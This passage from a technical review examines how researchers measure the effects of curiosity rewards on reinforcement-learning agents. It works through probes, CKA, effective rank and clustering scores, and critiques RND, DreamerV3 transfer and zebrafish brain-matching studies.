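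Gaze also changed over time. With γ-Progress, the agent often concentrated on the animal-like sphere early in training, then looked at it less once its predictions were accurate. Measuring gaze only at the end of training would have missed this change. Across agents, early gaze predicted the world model's final performance better than the model's early performance did. This makes early gaze a useful warning sign of poor final performance, but the agents had different rewards, which could have affected gaze and learning separately.

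Neither experiment shows which parts of the view drove the agent's next action. Kim's agent received the positions of the objects in view, not images, plus the world model's predictions about the spheres it could not see, so a map of its inputs would partly reflect what the world model had learned. To separate where an agent looks from how strongly it responds to what it sees, we could record one sequence of camera views and play it to both a curious agent and a task agent, without letting their turns change the view. If both respond equally to the chasing sphere in the recording, but only the curious agent keeps it in view when free to turn, the reward has changed where the agent looks but not how strongly the sphere affects its choices.

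## Comparing the representations inside two networks

Two agents can respond equally to a chasing sphere but encode it differently. To compare the encodings, researchers run both networks on the same frames, record the activations and calculate a few summary numbers. These numbers can support different conclusions, because each measures only part of what a network encodes.

### Recording the activations

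1. Choose the network, usually the policy network because both agents have one.
2. Choose the layers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found that image classifiers trained on different datasets learned similar early layers but different later ones. If game-playing agents are alike in this, the effects of a curiosity reward are more likely to appear in later layers, so it's worth recording several.
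3. Feed both networks the shared test frames in the same order.
4. Store the activations of each layer as a matrix with one row per frame and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean.

Comparing column 1 of one matrix with column 1 of the other doesn't work because hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out. If we swap two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, the network computes exactly the same function. The random starting weights largely determine which neuron ends up with which role.

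Suppose four frames show an agent with or without a key, on the left or right of a room, one frame for each combination. Networks A and B have two neurons each, and network C has one.

| Frame | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, left | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Key, right | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| No key, left | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | −2 |
| No key, right | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −2 |

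A and B contain the same information, but the correlation between their first neurons is zero because A's first neuron encodes the key and B's encodes the side. Matching the most similar neurons would solve this case, but it would not fully work if a network spread both facts over both neurons, for example with one encoding key plus side and the other key minus side.

### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts one quantity from the activations. If h is the list of activations for a frame, the prediction is

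ŷ = w·h + b

The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on some frames, leaving the network unchanged, and tests the probe on others. For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the agent holds the key, the usual score is accuracy. For a continuous quantity, such as the agent's position, it is R², the fraction of the variance that the probe predicts. The researcher fits separate weights for each network, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter. In the example, the weights (1, 0) read the key from A and (0, 1) read it from B, but no weights can read the side from C.

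Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the training frames in the test set. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of robot policies, avoids this by keeping each demonstration in a single set and, in a stricter test, keeping each task in a single set. It also fits probes to random projections and to the robot's joint readings as baselines. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent baselines are an untrained network and the raw pixels. If a probe on the raw pixels predicts the quantity just as well, the network hasn't made it easier to read.

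A powerful enough probe can also learn a task by memorising examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on a language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, and also trained them on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a fixed random label. A probe could learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked two of the model's layers differently. The first had slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4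 against 26.0).

In a maze, we could give each floor square a random label and use it for every frame recorded there. For continuous targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) trains a control probe on shuffled values and calculates 1 − (probe error / control error). If a probe misses the agent's position by one square on average and the control probe misses by four, the score is 0.75.

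The control has to test for the specific shortcut we suspect the probe is using. Agents in DoorKey usually hold the key late in an attempt, so if the agent has a memory, a probe for the key might detect elapsed time instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem with a language model, because the outcome its probes predicted was more common early in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but breaks any other link between the states and the labels. In DoorKey, we could shuffle the key labels among frames from the same time step.

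Selectivity can also be low for a good representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises the assumption that a representation contains nothing that helps with random labels. If a curious agent encodes each square distinctly, a probe can easily learn a random label for each one, which lowers the probe's selectivity. We should report accuracy on both the real task and the random-label task, not just the difference.

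Even a selective probe shows only that information is available in the activations. The network may encode which side of the room the agent is on, taken from the image, without using it to choose actions. Testing whether the network uses this information requires changing the activations. Probes for novelty have the same limitation, and treating their results as evidence of a motive requires further assumptions.

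### Centred kernel alignment

Probes test quantities we thought to name. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers by asking whether two networks treat the same pairs of frames as similar. For centred activation matrices X and Y, the linear version from Kornblith and colleagues is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The result lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't change if we reorder the neurons, rotate the activations or multiply them all by the same number.

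For networks A and B, the entries of BᵀA are 0, 4, 4 and 0, so the numerator is 32. AᵀA and BᵀB each have two 4s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has a norm of √32, and CKA = 32/32 = 1. For A and C, the numerator is 8² = 64 and the denominator is √32 × 16 = 90.5, so CKA is 0.71. A network that encoded only the side would also have a CKA of 0.71 with A, but 0 with C. Two curious agents could therefore have the same CKA with a task agent and a CKA of 0 with each other.

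CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most. If we multiply the activation of A's key neuron by ten, the CKA between A and C rises from 0.71 to 0.99995, although a linear probe can still read the side from A and not from C. One network could therefore lack a small signal that determines the agent's next action, and the score would barely change.

The rows must also refer to the same inputs. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared a network's activations on training levels with its activations on unseen levels and found a CKA of 0.26 in one game. Comparing training levels with other training levels gave 0.25, and shuffling the rows reduced both scores to 0.04. The original scores reflected the fact that the rows were paired by time step, and had little to do with whether the levels were familiar.

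Shuffling also shows how much similarity to expect by chance. Keshari gives the average similarity for randomly paired rows as √(PR_X · PR_Y)/(n − 1), where n is the number of frames and PR, the participation ratio, estimates how many directions the activations vary in. Networks A and B each have a participation ratio of 2, so with four frames the chance level is 2/3. With participation ratios of 25, it is 0.25 for 101 frames and 0.025 for 1,001. Layers whose activations vary in more directions have a higher chance level, so we should compare each score with the chance level for the layers it came from.

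Agents trained on the same reward with different seeds also differ, so we need to measure that difference as a baseline. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses CKA to compare separate training runs in this way. If pairs of task agents average 0.7, a CKA of 0.7 between a curious agent and a task agent is no evidence that the curiosity reward changed anything. With five agents per group, the 25 mixed pairs aren't independent because each agent appears in five of them. We can test the difference between the groups by recalculating it for all 252 ways of dividing the ten agents into two groups of five.

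CKA can also underestimate the similarity of layers of different types, as *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns.

A low CKA shows that two networks represent states differently, but to judge which is better we need an outside standard, such as the layout of the maze. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) counts the actions D needed to get from each state to every other, turns this into a similarity γ^D, and calculates the CKA between these similarities and the network's. With γ = 0.9, two states three actions apart have a similarity of 0.73. If a curious agent has a higher CKA with the maze than a task agent does, its representation is more map-like, which may or may not help with the task.

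### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a layer uses. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, use a common version based on the singular values σ of the activation matrix, which measure its extent in each direction:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i = σ_i / Σσ

Network A has two equal singular values, so its effective rank is 2, while network C's is 1. Multiplying A's key neuron by ten makes the ratio of its singular values 10:1 and reduces its effective rank to 1.36. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another version of effective rank, which counts the singular values needed to reach 99% of their sum. This version would still give 2 for the rescaled network, so results from the two versions are not interchangeable.

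Adding independent noise to every neuron would generally raise the rank, so a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean a richer representation. The rank also depends on how varied the frames are, so the comparison should use the same frames for both networks.

A higher rank also doesn't reliably mean better performance. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that rank correlated with performance across a narrow range of training settings but not across a broad one. Some low-rank agents did very well, and some high-rank agents did badly.

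Two networks can also have similar ranks overall but differ in particular kinds of state. Tommaselli and colleagues trained two network architectures to control Spot, a four-legged robot, and measured the effective rank of the matrix describing how each action responds to each input. Over all states, the architectures had almost equal ranks, 9.77 and 9.85. The first architecture's rank was 1.36 higher when most feet were off the ground than when most were on it, while the second's was only 0.11 higher. For a curious agent, we might calculate the rank separately for frames near doors and frames elsewhere.

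### Clustering scores and two-dimensional plots

Clustering scores measure how well a layer separates groups of frames, such as frames from different rooms. For the silhouette score, let a be a frame's average distance to the other frames in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75. The researcher averages the scores of all frames, and an average near 0 means the groups are barely separated.

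The meaning of a clustering score depends on how the groups were chosen. If each group contains the activations from one room, a high score means that activations differ strongly between rooms. If an algorithm found the groups in the activations themselves, a high score means only that the activations form clumps, which may correspond to background colours. A good representation can also score poorly. An agent in a long corridor might encode its position perfectly along a continuous line with no separate clusters. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites clustering scores as evidence of better representations in curious agents, but calculates them from a separate autoencoder rather than the agents' own encoders.

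Papers often show clusters in a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE or UMAP, methods that try to keep neighbouring points together. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE plot can show perfectly separated clusters when the original data have almost none. Adding a constant to every squared distance between points doesn't change which plots t-SNE can produce. Suppose points are 1 apart within groups and 3 apart between them. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 1,001 and 1,009. The points are now almost equally far apart and the silhouette score is 0.004, but the possible plots are the same. The paper also proves that t-SNE cannot show an extreme outlier as far away from everything else, so a plot could hide how much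 a curious agent's representation of one unusual room differs from the rest.

Running a non-linear projection several times is useful but not enough to show that its clusters are real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that the clusters changed from run to run on some datasets, while on others the plots were very stable but fitted noise. Distances between clusters are also unreliable, although *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret them.

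Plots of activations are even harder to interpret when comparing two agents. Separate plots have unrelated axes, so a cluster appearing at the top of one and the bottom of the other doesn't show that the agents differ. A shared plot may split the agents' activations into two clusters simply because neuron 12 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in the other. It is safer to calculate scores from the original activations and use plots only to suggest what to test.

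### An RND loss without exploration

Guiducci and colleagues asked how curiosity changes the representation in an Elastic Decision Transformer. This network predicts the next action from a sequence of past states, actions and desired returns, and varies how much history it uses. It learns from stored data, which here came from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour. The data covered four simulated bodies (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), each with a "medium" dataset of about one million steps and a noisier "medium-replay" dataset of about two million.

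They trained three versions. The baseline used the ordinary training loss. The other two added the prediction error of Random Network Distillation, calculated in one version from the state embedding (the network's first encoding of the body's state) and in the other from the transformer's output. In both cases,

total loss = ordinary loss + ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

where x is the embedding or the output. The added term is not a reward. The network never acts during training, so nothing can lead it to new states, and all three versions learn from the same data.

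The term is an auxiliary loss, and it works in the opposite direction from a curiosity reward. An agent with an RND reward seeks out states with high prediction error, whereas this network adjusts its encoding to reduce the error. The term's effects on the encoding are worth studying, but they can't show what a search for novelty would do.

The researchers trained five seeds of each version and compared their normalised scores. With the loss at the transformer's output, the Walker2d score on the medium data rose from 68.50 to 73.50, with standard deviations of 2.03 and 4.29 across seeds. This is the largest improvement, with a p-value of about 0.06 by Welch's t-test. None of the 16 comparisons with the baseline is significant at the usual 5% level, although the paper describes one on Hopper (81.56 against 84.67) as significant. The baseline did best on Ant's medium-replay data.

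For the embeddings, they calculated three quantities:

- **Covariance trace:** the total variance across all dimensions, which they interpret as compactness when it is low.
- **Mean length:** the average distance of an embedding from zero.
- **Cosine similarity:** the average over pairs of embeddings, which they interpret as orthogonality when it is low.

The first two measures, mean embedding length and covariance trace, are nearly the same measurement. The average squared length equals the trace plus the squared length of the average embedding, and that second term is small here. For the Ant baseline, the squared mean length is 24.92² = 621.0 and the trace is 620.8.

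A low average cosine similarity is also weak evidence that embeddings are orthogonal. If half the embeddings are at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), the average similarity between pairs is about zero, yet they all lie on one line. A low average shows that the embeddings don't all point in a similar direction, but not that the network encodes different facts separately.

Each cell below gives the medium-data results for the baseline, the version with the loss at the embedding, and the version with the loss at the transformer's output, in that order.

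| Task | Score | Covariance trace | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 88.84 / 90.49 / 89.01 | 620.76 / 526.00 / 572.99 | 0.0288 / 0.0356 / 0.0278 |
| HalfCheetah | 42.30 / 42.46 / 42.18 | 627.99 / 632.01 / 563.11 | 0.0270 / 0.0272 / 0.0439 |
| Hopper | 57.49 / 59.31 / 59.63 | 584.58 / 508.99 / 642.66 | 0.0795 / 0.0818 / 0.1167 |
| Walker2d | 68.50 / 69.44 / 73.50 | 608.42 / 523.33 / 568.98 | 0.0811 / 0.0825 / 0.0731 |

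### Recomputing the correlations

Guiducci and colleagues conclude that the added loss shapes the embedding in ways that explain the improved performance. Their main evidence is four correlations, one per task, between the score and an embedding measure. We can reproduce them all from the table, and each uses just three points, one per version of the network.

With three points, the p-value of a correlation r is (2/π)·arccos|r|, assuming normally distributed data. Ant's correlation of −0.907 therefore has a p-value of 0.28. The last column below repeats the calculation with the medium-replay results.

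| Task | Measure | Reported correlation | p-value | Same correlation on medium-replay data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Covariance trace | −0.907 | 0.28 | +0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | Covariance trace | +0.850 | 0.35 | +0.25 |
| Hopper | Cosine similarity | +0.658 | 0.54 | +0.97 |
| Walker2d | Cosine similarity | −0.950 | 0.20 | −0.93 |

None of these correlations is close to significant. With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 in size to reach the 5% threshold, and half of all correlations between unrelated numbers exceed 0.71 in size. The paper also describes these as the strongest correlation for each task, and choosing the strongest makes large values more likely. With two independent measures, the stronger correlation exceeds 0.90 in size half the time by chance. For Ant, the table omits the strongest correlation, which is +0.98 between cosine similarity and the score.

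Lower variance goes with better scores in Ant but worse scores in HalfCheetah. The paper's explanation is that each task needs its own kind of representation. That is possible, but chance could produce the same pattern. The medium-replay data offer a partial check, since the measures were chosen on the medium data. There, the correlation reverses sign in Ant and keeps its sign in the other three tasks. By chance alone, at least three of the four signs would match 31% of the time. Walker2d's correlations are similar in both datasets and deserve a follow-up, though together they rest on only six points.

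Another problem is that each point pairs a score averaged over five seeds with embeddings from only the best-performing model. That model's geometry may not be typical of the networks whose scores were averaged.

The paper's significance tests on the embeddings have the same weakness. Several p-values are below 0.001, but the researchers got their repeated measurements by running each selected model for three episodes. The reported p-values are consistent with a test on nine numbers, three from each of three networks. Because such a test includes only one training run per version, it can show that these three networks differ, but not that the added loss caused the difference.

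The claim that the loss at the embedding "consistently" makes it more compact is close to true. The covariance trace falls by 8–15% in seven of the eight combinations of task and dataset, and rises slightly, from 628 to 632, for HalfCheetah on the medium data. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, at least seven falls out of eight would occur 3.5% of the time. The claim that the loss at the transformer's output makes embeddings more orthogonal has less support, since cosine similarity falls in only four of the eight combinations.

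The embeddings may be compact because training can reduce the added loss by shrinking them, without learning anything about which states are novel. RND's target network here is a single linear layer with no constant term, so halving an embedding halves the target's output. If the predictor's relative error stays the same, the added loss falls to a quarter.

Each model also controlled the body while producing its embeddings, so some of the differences may come from behaviour rather than from the encoder.

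The study provides fairly consistent evidence that adding the loss at the embedding is associated with smaller embeddings. A stronger study would run the stored D4RL states through all 15 trained networks for each task and look for correlations among seeds within each version. It should also include a version with a plain penalty on embedding size. If the penalty produced the same geometry and scores, RND would not be needed to explain them. Testing a curiosity reward would require a different experiment, in which the bonus changes which actions the network learns to prefer.

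### Probing agents trained on curiosity rewards

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) used curiosity as a reward and blocked the curiosity module's gradients from reaching the policy's encoder. They trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 different intrinsic rewards, using the same architecture and 50 million decisions each time. Then they froze each network, fixed the fly in place above a ball, switched off its vision and sense of smell, and recorded nine half-hour runs.

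The researchers tested whether a linear probe could predict if a simulated fly would turn left or right from its network's activations 8 to 15 seconds earlier. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for left and right turns, so always answering "left" scores 50%. For comparison, they applied the same probe to brain recordings of real flies.

| Agent | Best network layers | Raw body input | Recent speed and turning only |
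|---|---|---|---|
| Skill discovery (DIAYN) | 82.1% | 79.1% | 74.7% |
| *Never Give Up* reward | 65.4% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Untrained DIAYN network | 53.9% | 54.5% | 52.3% |
| Real flies | 66.5% | n/a | 60.5% |

The comparison with the untrained network shows that not just any network in this body would produce such a result. However, the raw-input column shows that much of the information about the next turn was already in the fly's posture. For *Never Give Up*, the probe did better on the body's joint readings than on any of the network's layers, and for DIAYN it did only three points better on the network than on those readings.

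A control task might reduce the DIAYN result further. Each DIAYN run used one skill throughout, and the skills were strongly biased toward one direction. A run one standard deviation from an even split would have nearly ten turns one way for each turn the other. The researchers split the data by individual turns, so the probe trained and tested on turns from the same runs. It could score well by identifying the run and predicting its usual direction, without detecting any sign of a coming turn. Shuffling the turn labels within each run would measure how much of the 82% comes from this. The same concern applies to the real flies, some of which turned almost entirely one way.

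The study's results can't be used to compare curiosity with task reward. Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction, so the probe had nothing to distinguish and they have no scores. These nine included the agents trained with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and RND. The task-trained agent also turned only to the right, and it had trained in different arenas for a fifth as long. Each reward had only one seed. A probe target that every agent encounters, such as the position of an obstacle in a shared set of recordings, would have avoided the missing scores.

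*Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it) on camera images from a simulated robot arm that chose its own movements. The arm's policy took the compressed image as input. After ten million steps, the researchers measured each version's reconstruction error on the same 3,000 images. Rewarding the arm for finding images that were hard to reconstruct gave an error 21% lower than random movement did. Adding a reward for movements whose results were less predictable than expected reduced the error by another 14.5%.

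The comparison included no agent trained on a task, so it is between kinds of curiosity. Reconstruction error also averages over the whole image, so an encoder could lose a small object with almost no effect on the score. In a 320 × 320 pixel image, for example, a 10 × 10 pixel object covers about 0.1% of the area. Keller and colleagues instead judge what a network has learned by how well it supports control afterwards.

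## Testing what curiosity-gathered experience teaches a world model

A researcher can test a world model through control by attaching a new policy to the trained model and measuring how well and how quickly that policy learns a task. Suppose an agent has explored a maze where a key opens a door. If its world model predicts that the door opens only when the agent holds the key, a new policy can learn to fetch the key by practising on the model's predictions. If the model predicts that the door always stays shut, the policy can't learn to use the key without practising in the real maze.

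Probes and similarity scores can miss this difference, since both models may encode the key equally well. A transfer test would reveal it, but only if the task involves the door. The test score also depends on how the new policy trains, not just on the world model.

AIhub's *Plan2Explore* (2020) describes an early agent that explored without a task and then solved new tasks by planning with its world model. Keller and colleagues used the same basic method to compare 24 intrinsic rewards.

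### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Nine of the rewards pay for prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress (curiosity). Four pay for visiting sparsely visited regions (entropy). The other eleven pay for actions or skills with distinguishable results (competency). All 24 run inside DreamerV3, where training repeats four steps:

1. The exploration policy acts, and the agent stores the experience in a replay buffer, which holds up to 500,000 steps.
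2. The world model trains on stored sequences. It learns to predict its own next internal state, so that it can later run without observations.
3. Starting from stored states, the world model generates imagined sequences of 15 steps. The curiosity module computes a reward for each step, and the exploration policy trains on these rewards.
4. A separate network learns to predict the task reward from the stored experience. A task policy trains on imagined sequences using the predicted rewards, but does not collect any data.

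Blocked gradients keep the curiosity module and the task-reward predictor from changing the world model directly, but curiosity still affects the model through the experience the agent gathers. The world model also affects the curiosity reward, so different things may count as novel for two agents that share a reward formula but learn representations differently. Mantiuk and colleagues also found this two-way interaction in their gridworld agents.

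Keller and colleagues compared three ways of learning the representation. DreamerV3 reconstructs the current observation from the internal state. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's features of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer predicts its features of the current one. Without a safeguard, the last two could succeed by making every feature constant. Their loss prevents this:

loss = Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + 0.0005 Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

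C_ij is the correlation between predicted feature i and actual feature j. A constant feature has no correlation with anything, so it adds 1 to the loss. Two features that duplicate each other add only 0.001, even if the model predicts both perfectly. The loss therefore discourages constant features much more strongly than redundant ones.

### Scores before any task practice

The first test used 25 simulated control tasks, with joint readings as input and one million steps of exploration. Many of the rewards led to task policies that scored as well as an agent trained on the task. Disagreement between models, the information-gain reward from Joseph and colleagues, and *Never Give Up* scored highest, with similar results. The error bars on these averages come from resampling the tasks, so they don't show variation between training runs.

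Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools, was much harder. Some achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, depend on earlier ones. After five million steps of exploration from images, the best combination of reward and representation reached 51% of the task-trained reference's score. Plain prediction error did well, but many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks did no better than random exploration here.

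Keller and colleagues call these scores "zero-shot" because the agent never collects data to pursue the task. But the task policy needs the reward predictor, which trains on real task rewards found during exploration. If an explorer never makes a stone pickaxe, the predictor has no example of the reward for making one. A poor score could then result from missing reward examples, even if the world model's predictions are good.

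The task-trained reference differs from the curious agents in its reward, its data, and how its world model is trained. In this framework, errors in predicting the task reward change the world model of a task-trained agent but not that of a curious agent. The 24 curious agents are therefore better matched with one another than with the task-trained agent. A task-trained agent whose world model gets no gradients from the task reward would be a closer match.

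A two-legged body called Walker provided a test of reuse. Agents explored in the environment for standing, and then the researchers tested whether the resulting world model could support walking and running. For comparison, they trained another agent to stand and used its world model in the same way. They calculated

gain = 100 × (return with the curious agent's model − return with the standing agent's model) / return of an agent trained on the tested task

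For running, the denominator is about 553. If the two models supported returns of 300 and 190, the gain would be 100 × 110/553, or about 20%. A positive gain means that curious exploration prepared the model better for running than practice at standing did, not that the curious agent ran better than one trained to run.

The best way to learn the representation depended on the input. R2-Dreamer could support strong transfer from joint readings, while DreamerV3's reconstruction worked particularly well on images with curiosity and entropy rewards. Competency rewards did much worse on images. Keller and colleagues suspect that these rewards rely on estimates of mutual information that become unreliable with high-dimensional input.

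Transfer was also uneven in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm explored in the environment for a kettle-moving task. The model trained on experience gathered with RND supported perfect success at using the microwave. None of the rewards led to success with a hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL, an entropy reward, led to any with the bottom burner (20%). The researchers ran some of the methods with different versions of the code, so they advise against using these results to rank the methods precisely.

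### Learning a task with a head start

The second kind of test measured how much the world model helped an agent learn from new practice. Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the replay buffer but reset the task policy, its value estimates and the reward predictor. The new networks first trained for 5,000 updates with the world model frozen. The agent then practised the task while all the networks, including the world model, could change.

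After 500,000 steps of task practice in Craftax, the agent with a head start from the *Never Give Up* reward scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, or about 6.2 times as many.

This count excludes the five million steps of exploration. Including them, the curious agent took 5.5 million steps to reach a score that the agent trained from scratch reached in 3.11 million. Exploration would reduce the total number of steps only if the same world model helped with several tasks. Two tasks would be enough if each took 2.61 million fewer steps, as this one did. The factor of 6.2 is also approximate, because the curious agent was tested with its most probable actions, while the learning curve for the agent trained from scratch came from randomly sampled actions. If choosing the most probable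 action raises scores, the true factor is smaller.

The saved replay buffer may also account for some of the advantage. Even with a useless world model, an agent that starts with a full buffer has more training data than one that starts with an empty one. To separate the two effects, we could test one agent that keeps the world model but not the buffer, and another that keeps the buffer but starts with an untrained model. Without these controls, the result reflects the combined value of both.

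The amount of training in imagination also matters. On Walker with images, more imagined training before real practice improved both the initial score and later adaptation. In Craftax, increasing it from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the initial score but worsened adaptation. At 500,000 updates, the initial score improved no further and adaptation was much worse. The 500,000-update condition also differed in using task networks kept from the exploration phase, whereas the other two used new ones.

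Keller and colleagues suggest that Craftax world models may predict familiar situations well but poorly represent the events needed for further progress. A policy that trains longer on such a model may become more specialized to what the model already predicts. The ranking of world models could therefore change with the number of imagined updates, so it's worth testing more than one number.

### Simple rewards and elaborate ones

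Many of the 24 rewards extend simpler ones. The table below gives the average advantage over training from scratch after task practice, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score. It covers Walker with joint readings, Walker with images, and Craftax, each with all three ways of learning the representation.

| Simpler reward | Gain | Related rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in the world model's own features | 17.7% | Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 12.8% |
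| | | C-TeC, which predicts features of a later state | 0.8% |
| Disagreement between models | 19.8% | MAX, which compares probabilistic predictions | 18.0% |
| | | Information gain, from Joseph and colleagues | 10.7% |
| RND | 20.1% | *Never Give Up* | 23.8% |
| APT, based on distances between stored features | −1.7% | Proto-RL, which also learns prototypes of states | 25.8% |

Additional components helped in two of the four groups. The world model's features may already be good enough for measuring prediction error, so learning another set adds little. But these rewards were adapted to DreamerV3. For example, MAX used fewer models than the original, and APT learned its features with a different loss. Keller and colleagues caution that the differences in results can't be attributed to complexity alone.

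*Never Give Up* multiplies RND's long-term novelty by a measure of novelty within the current episode. Keller and colleagues think this extra memory explains its success in Craftax, where an agent has to combine steps over a long period. However, the exploration policy trains only on imagined sequences, where the episodic measure can compare a state only with earlier states in the same 15-step sequence, which is short for a game with long chains of achievements. Varying only the length of this memory would test the explanation.

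The study concludes that curiosity is the strongest family of rewards overall. Its evidence includes a score based on each reward's average rank, from 0 for the worst of the 24 to 100 for the best. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53, counting only the best four rewards in each family and the representation-learning method that suits them best.

Choosing the best four rewards from each family favors larger families. If the rewards were ranked at random, with the same ranking in every setting, the best four of nine curiosity rewards would average about 77 and the best four of eleven competency rewards about 82. The entropy rewards would average only 50, because there are only four and none is left out. The advantage would be smaller if the ranking changed between settings. The scores are therefore good evidence that competency rewards did poorly, but weak evidence that curiosity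 beats entropy. The zero-shot results are better evidence for curiosity over entropy, because they compare whole families and curiosity still came out ahead.

These returns don't identify which features a world model learned. Agents using two different world models might score equally in Craftax even though one model represents nearby enemies and the other represents the materials needed for tools. Probing both models for each kind of information would help distinguish them, and so would testing them on new tasks that depend on only one kind.

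### Matching a curious agent to a zebrafish brain

Researchers can also compare a network's activations with recordings from an animal. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of larval zebrafish, whose transparent bodies allow imaging of almost the whole brain. Each fish had its head fixed in place and saw stripes drifting past, as if a current were carrying it backwards. Swimming did not change what the fish saw. The fish swam for a while, gave up, rested and tried again.

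Earlier experiments had suggested a mechanism for this behaviour. Certain neurons signal that swimming has failed. Astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, accumulate this signal until they trigger a circuit that suppresses swimming.

The researchers designed a curiosity reward, called 3M-Progress, for a simulated swimmer in the same situation. It works as follows:

1. A swimmer that can move freely learns to reach a target for a task reward. Meanwhile, a forward model learns how swimming normally changes the view. The researchers then freeze this model.
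2. A new policy controls a swimmer whose head is fixed, and a second forward model learns what happens there.
3. At each step, the mismatch ε is the squared distance between the two models' predictions. With ε̄ for its running average, the curiosity reward is |ε̄ − ε|. A small penalty for effort encourages the agent to try resting.

Suppose ε is 0 when the agent rests, because both models predict the same drifting stripes. When the agent swims, only the frozen model predicts forward movement, and ε rises to 0.5. If the running average is 0.2, swimming earns 0.3 at first. As the agent keeps swimming, the average approaches 0.5 and the reward approaches zero. Stopping then returns ε to 0 and earns almost 0.5, so the reward encourages the agent to keep switching between swimming and resting.

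By ten million steps, the agent switched repeatedly between swimming and resting. Agents with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, RND, disagreement or γ-Progress settled into constant activity or constant rest.

Keller and colleagues compared activations by first averaging the activity around each switch from swimming to rest. They then matched every recorded neuron and astrocyte to the artificial unit whose activity correlated with it best. The same procedure applied to two fish gave an almost perfect correlation, which set the ceiling for a model's score.

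This follows the standard proposed in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), which compares how well a model fits the animals with how well the animals fit each other, and corrects for noisy recordings. To correct the raw correlation between two animals, divide it by the square root of the product of two reliabilities. For example, a raw correlation of 0.54 with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 becomes 0.54/√(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.9.

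The controls included the four other curiosity agents, an agent rewarded for saving energy, one rewarded for random actions, and an untrained network. Other controls, which had no trained policy, included white noise, a simple on–off controller based on the proposed brain circuit, and another fish's average brain activity. The 3M-Progress agent captured nearly all of the variance possible under the ceiling, and it was the only model that scored best on both brain activity and behaviour.

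Matching the fish's brain activity is less demanding than it sounds. Two components capture nearly all the variation in that activity during this behaviour, according to Hadi (2026) in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, an account of a talk on the study. A network's units therefore need to follow only a few patterns over time to match it. The agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicted about 60% of the neural variance even though it did not behave like a fish.

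The reward also contains much of the mechanism the comparison was meant to find. Its mismatch signal resembles the proposed role of the neurons, and its running average resembles that of the astrocytes. An agent that learns to predict this reward has good reason to track both quantities. The researchers designed the reward with the fish's behaviour and this circuit in mind, although they did not fit the agent to brain recordings.

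Behaviour may also have affected the neural scores. An agent that never stops has no natural transition from swimming to rest, so its activations are hard to align with the fish's. Giving every network the same recorded input would remove this effect. No control agent was trained only on an external task, so the study doesn't show whether curiosity produces a better match than task reward.

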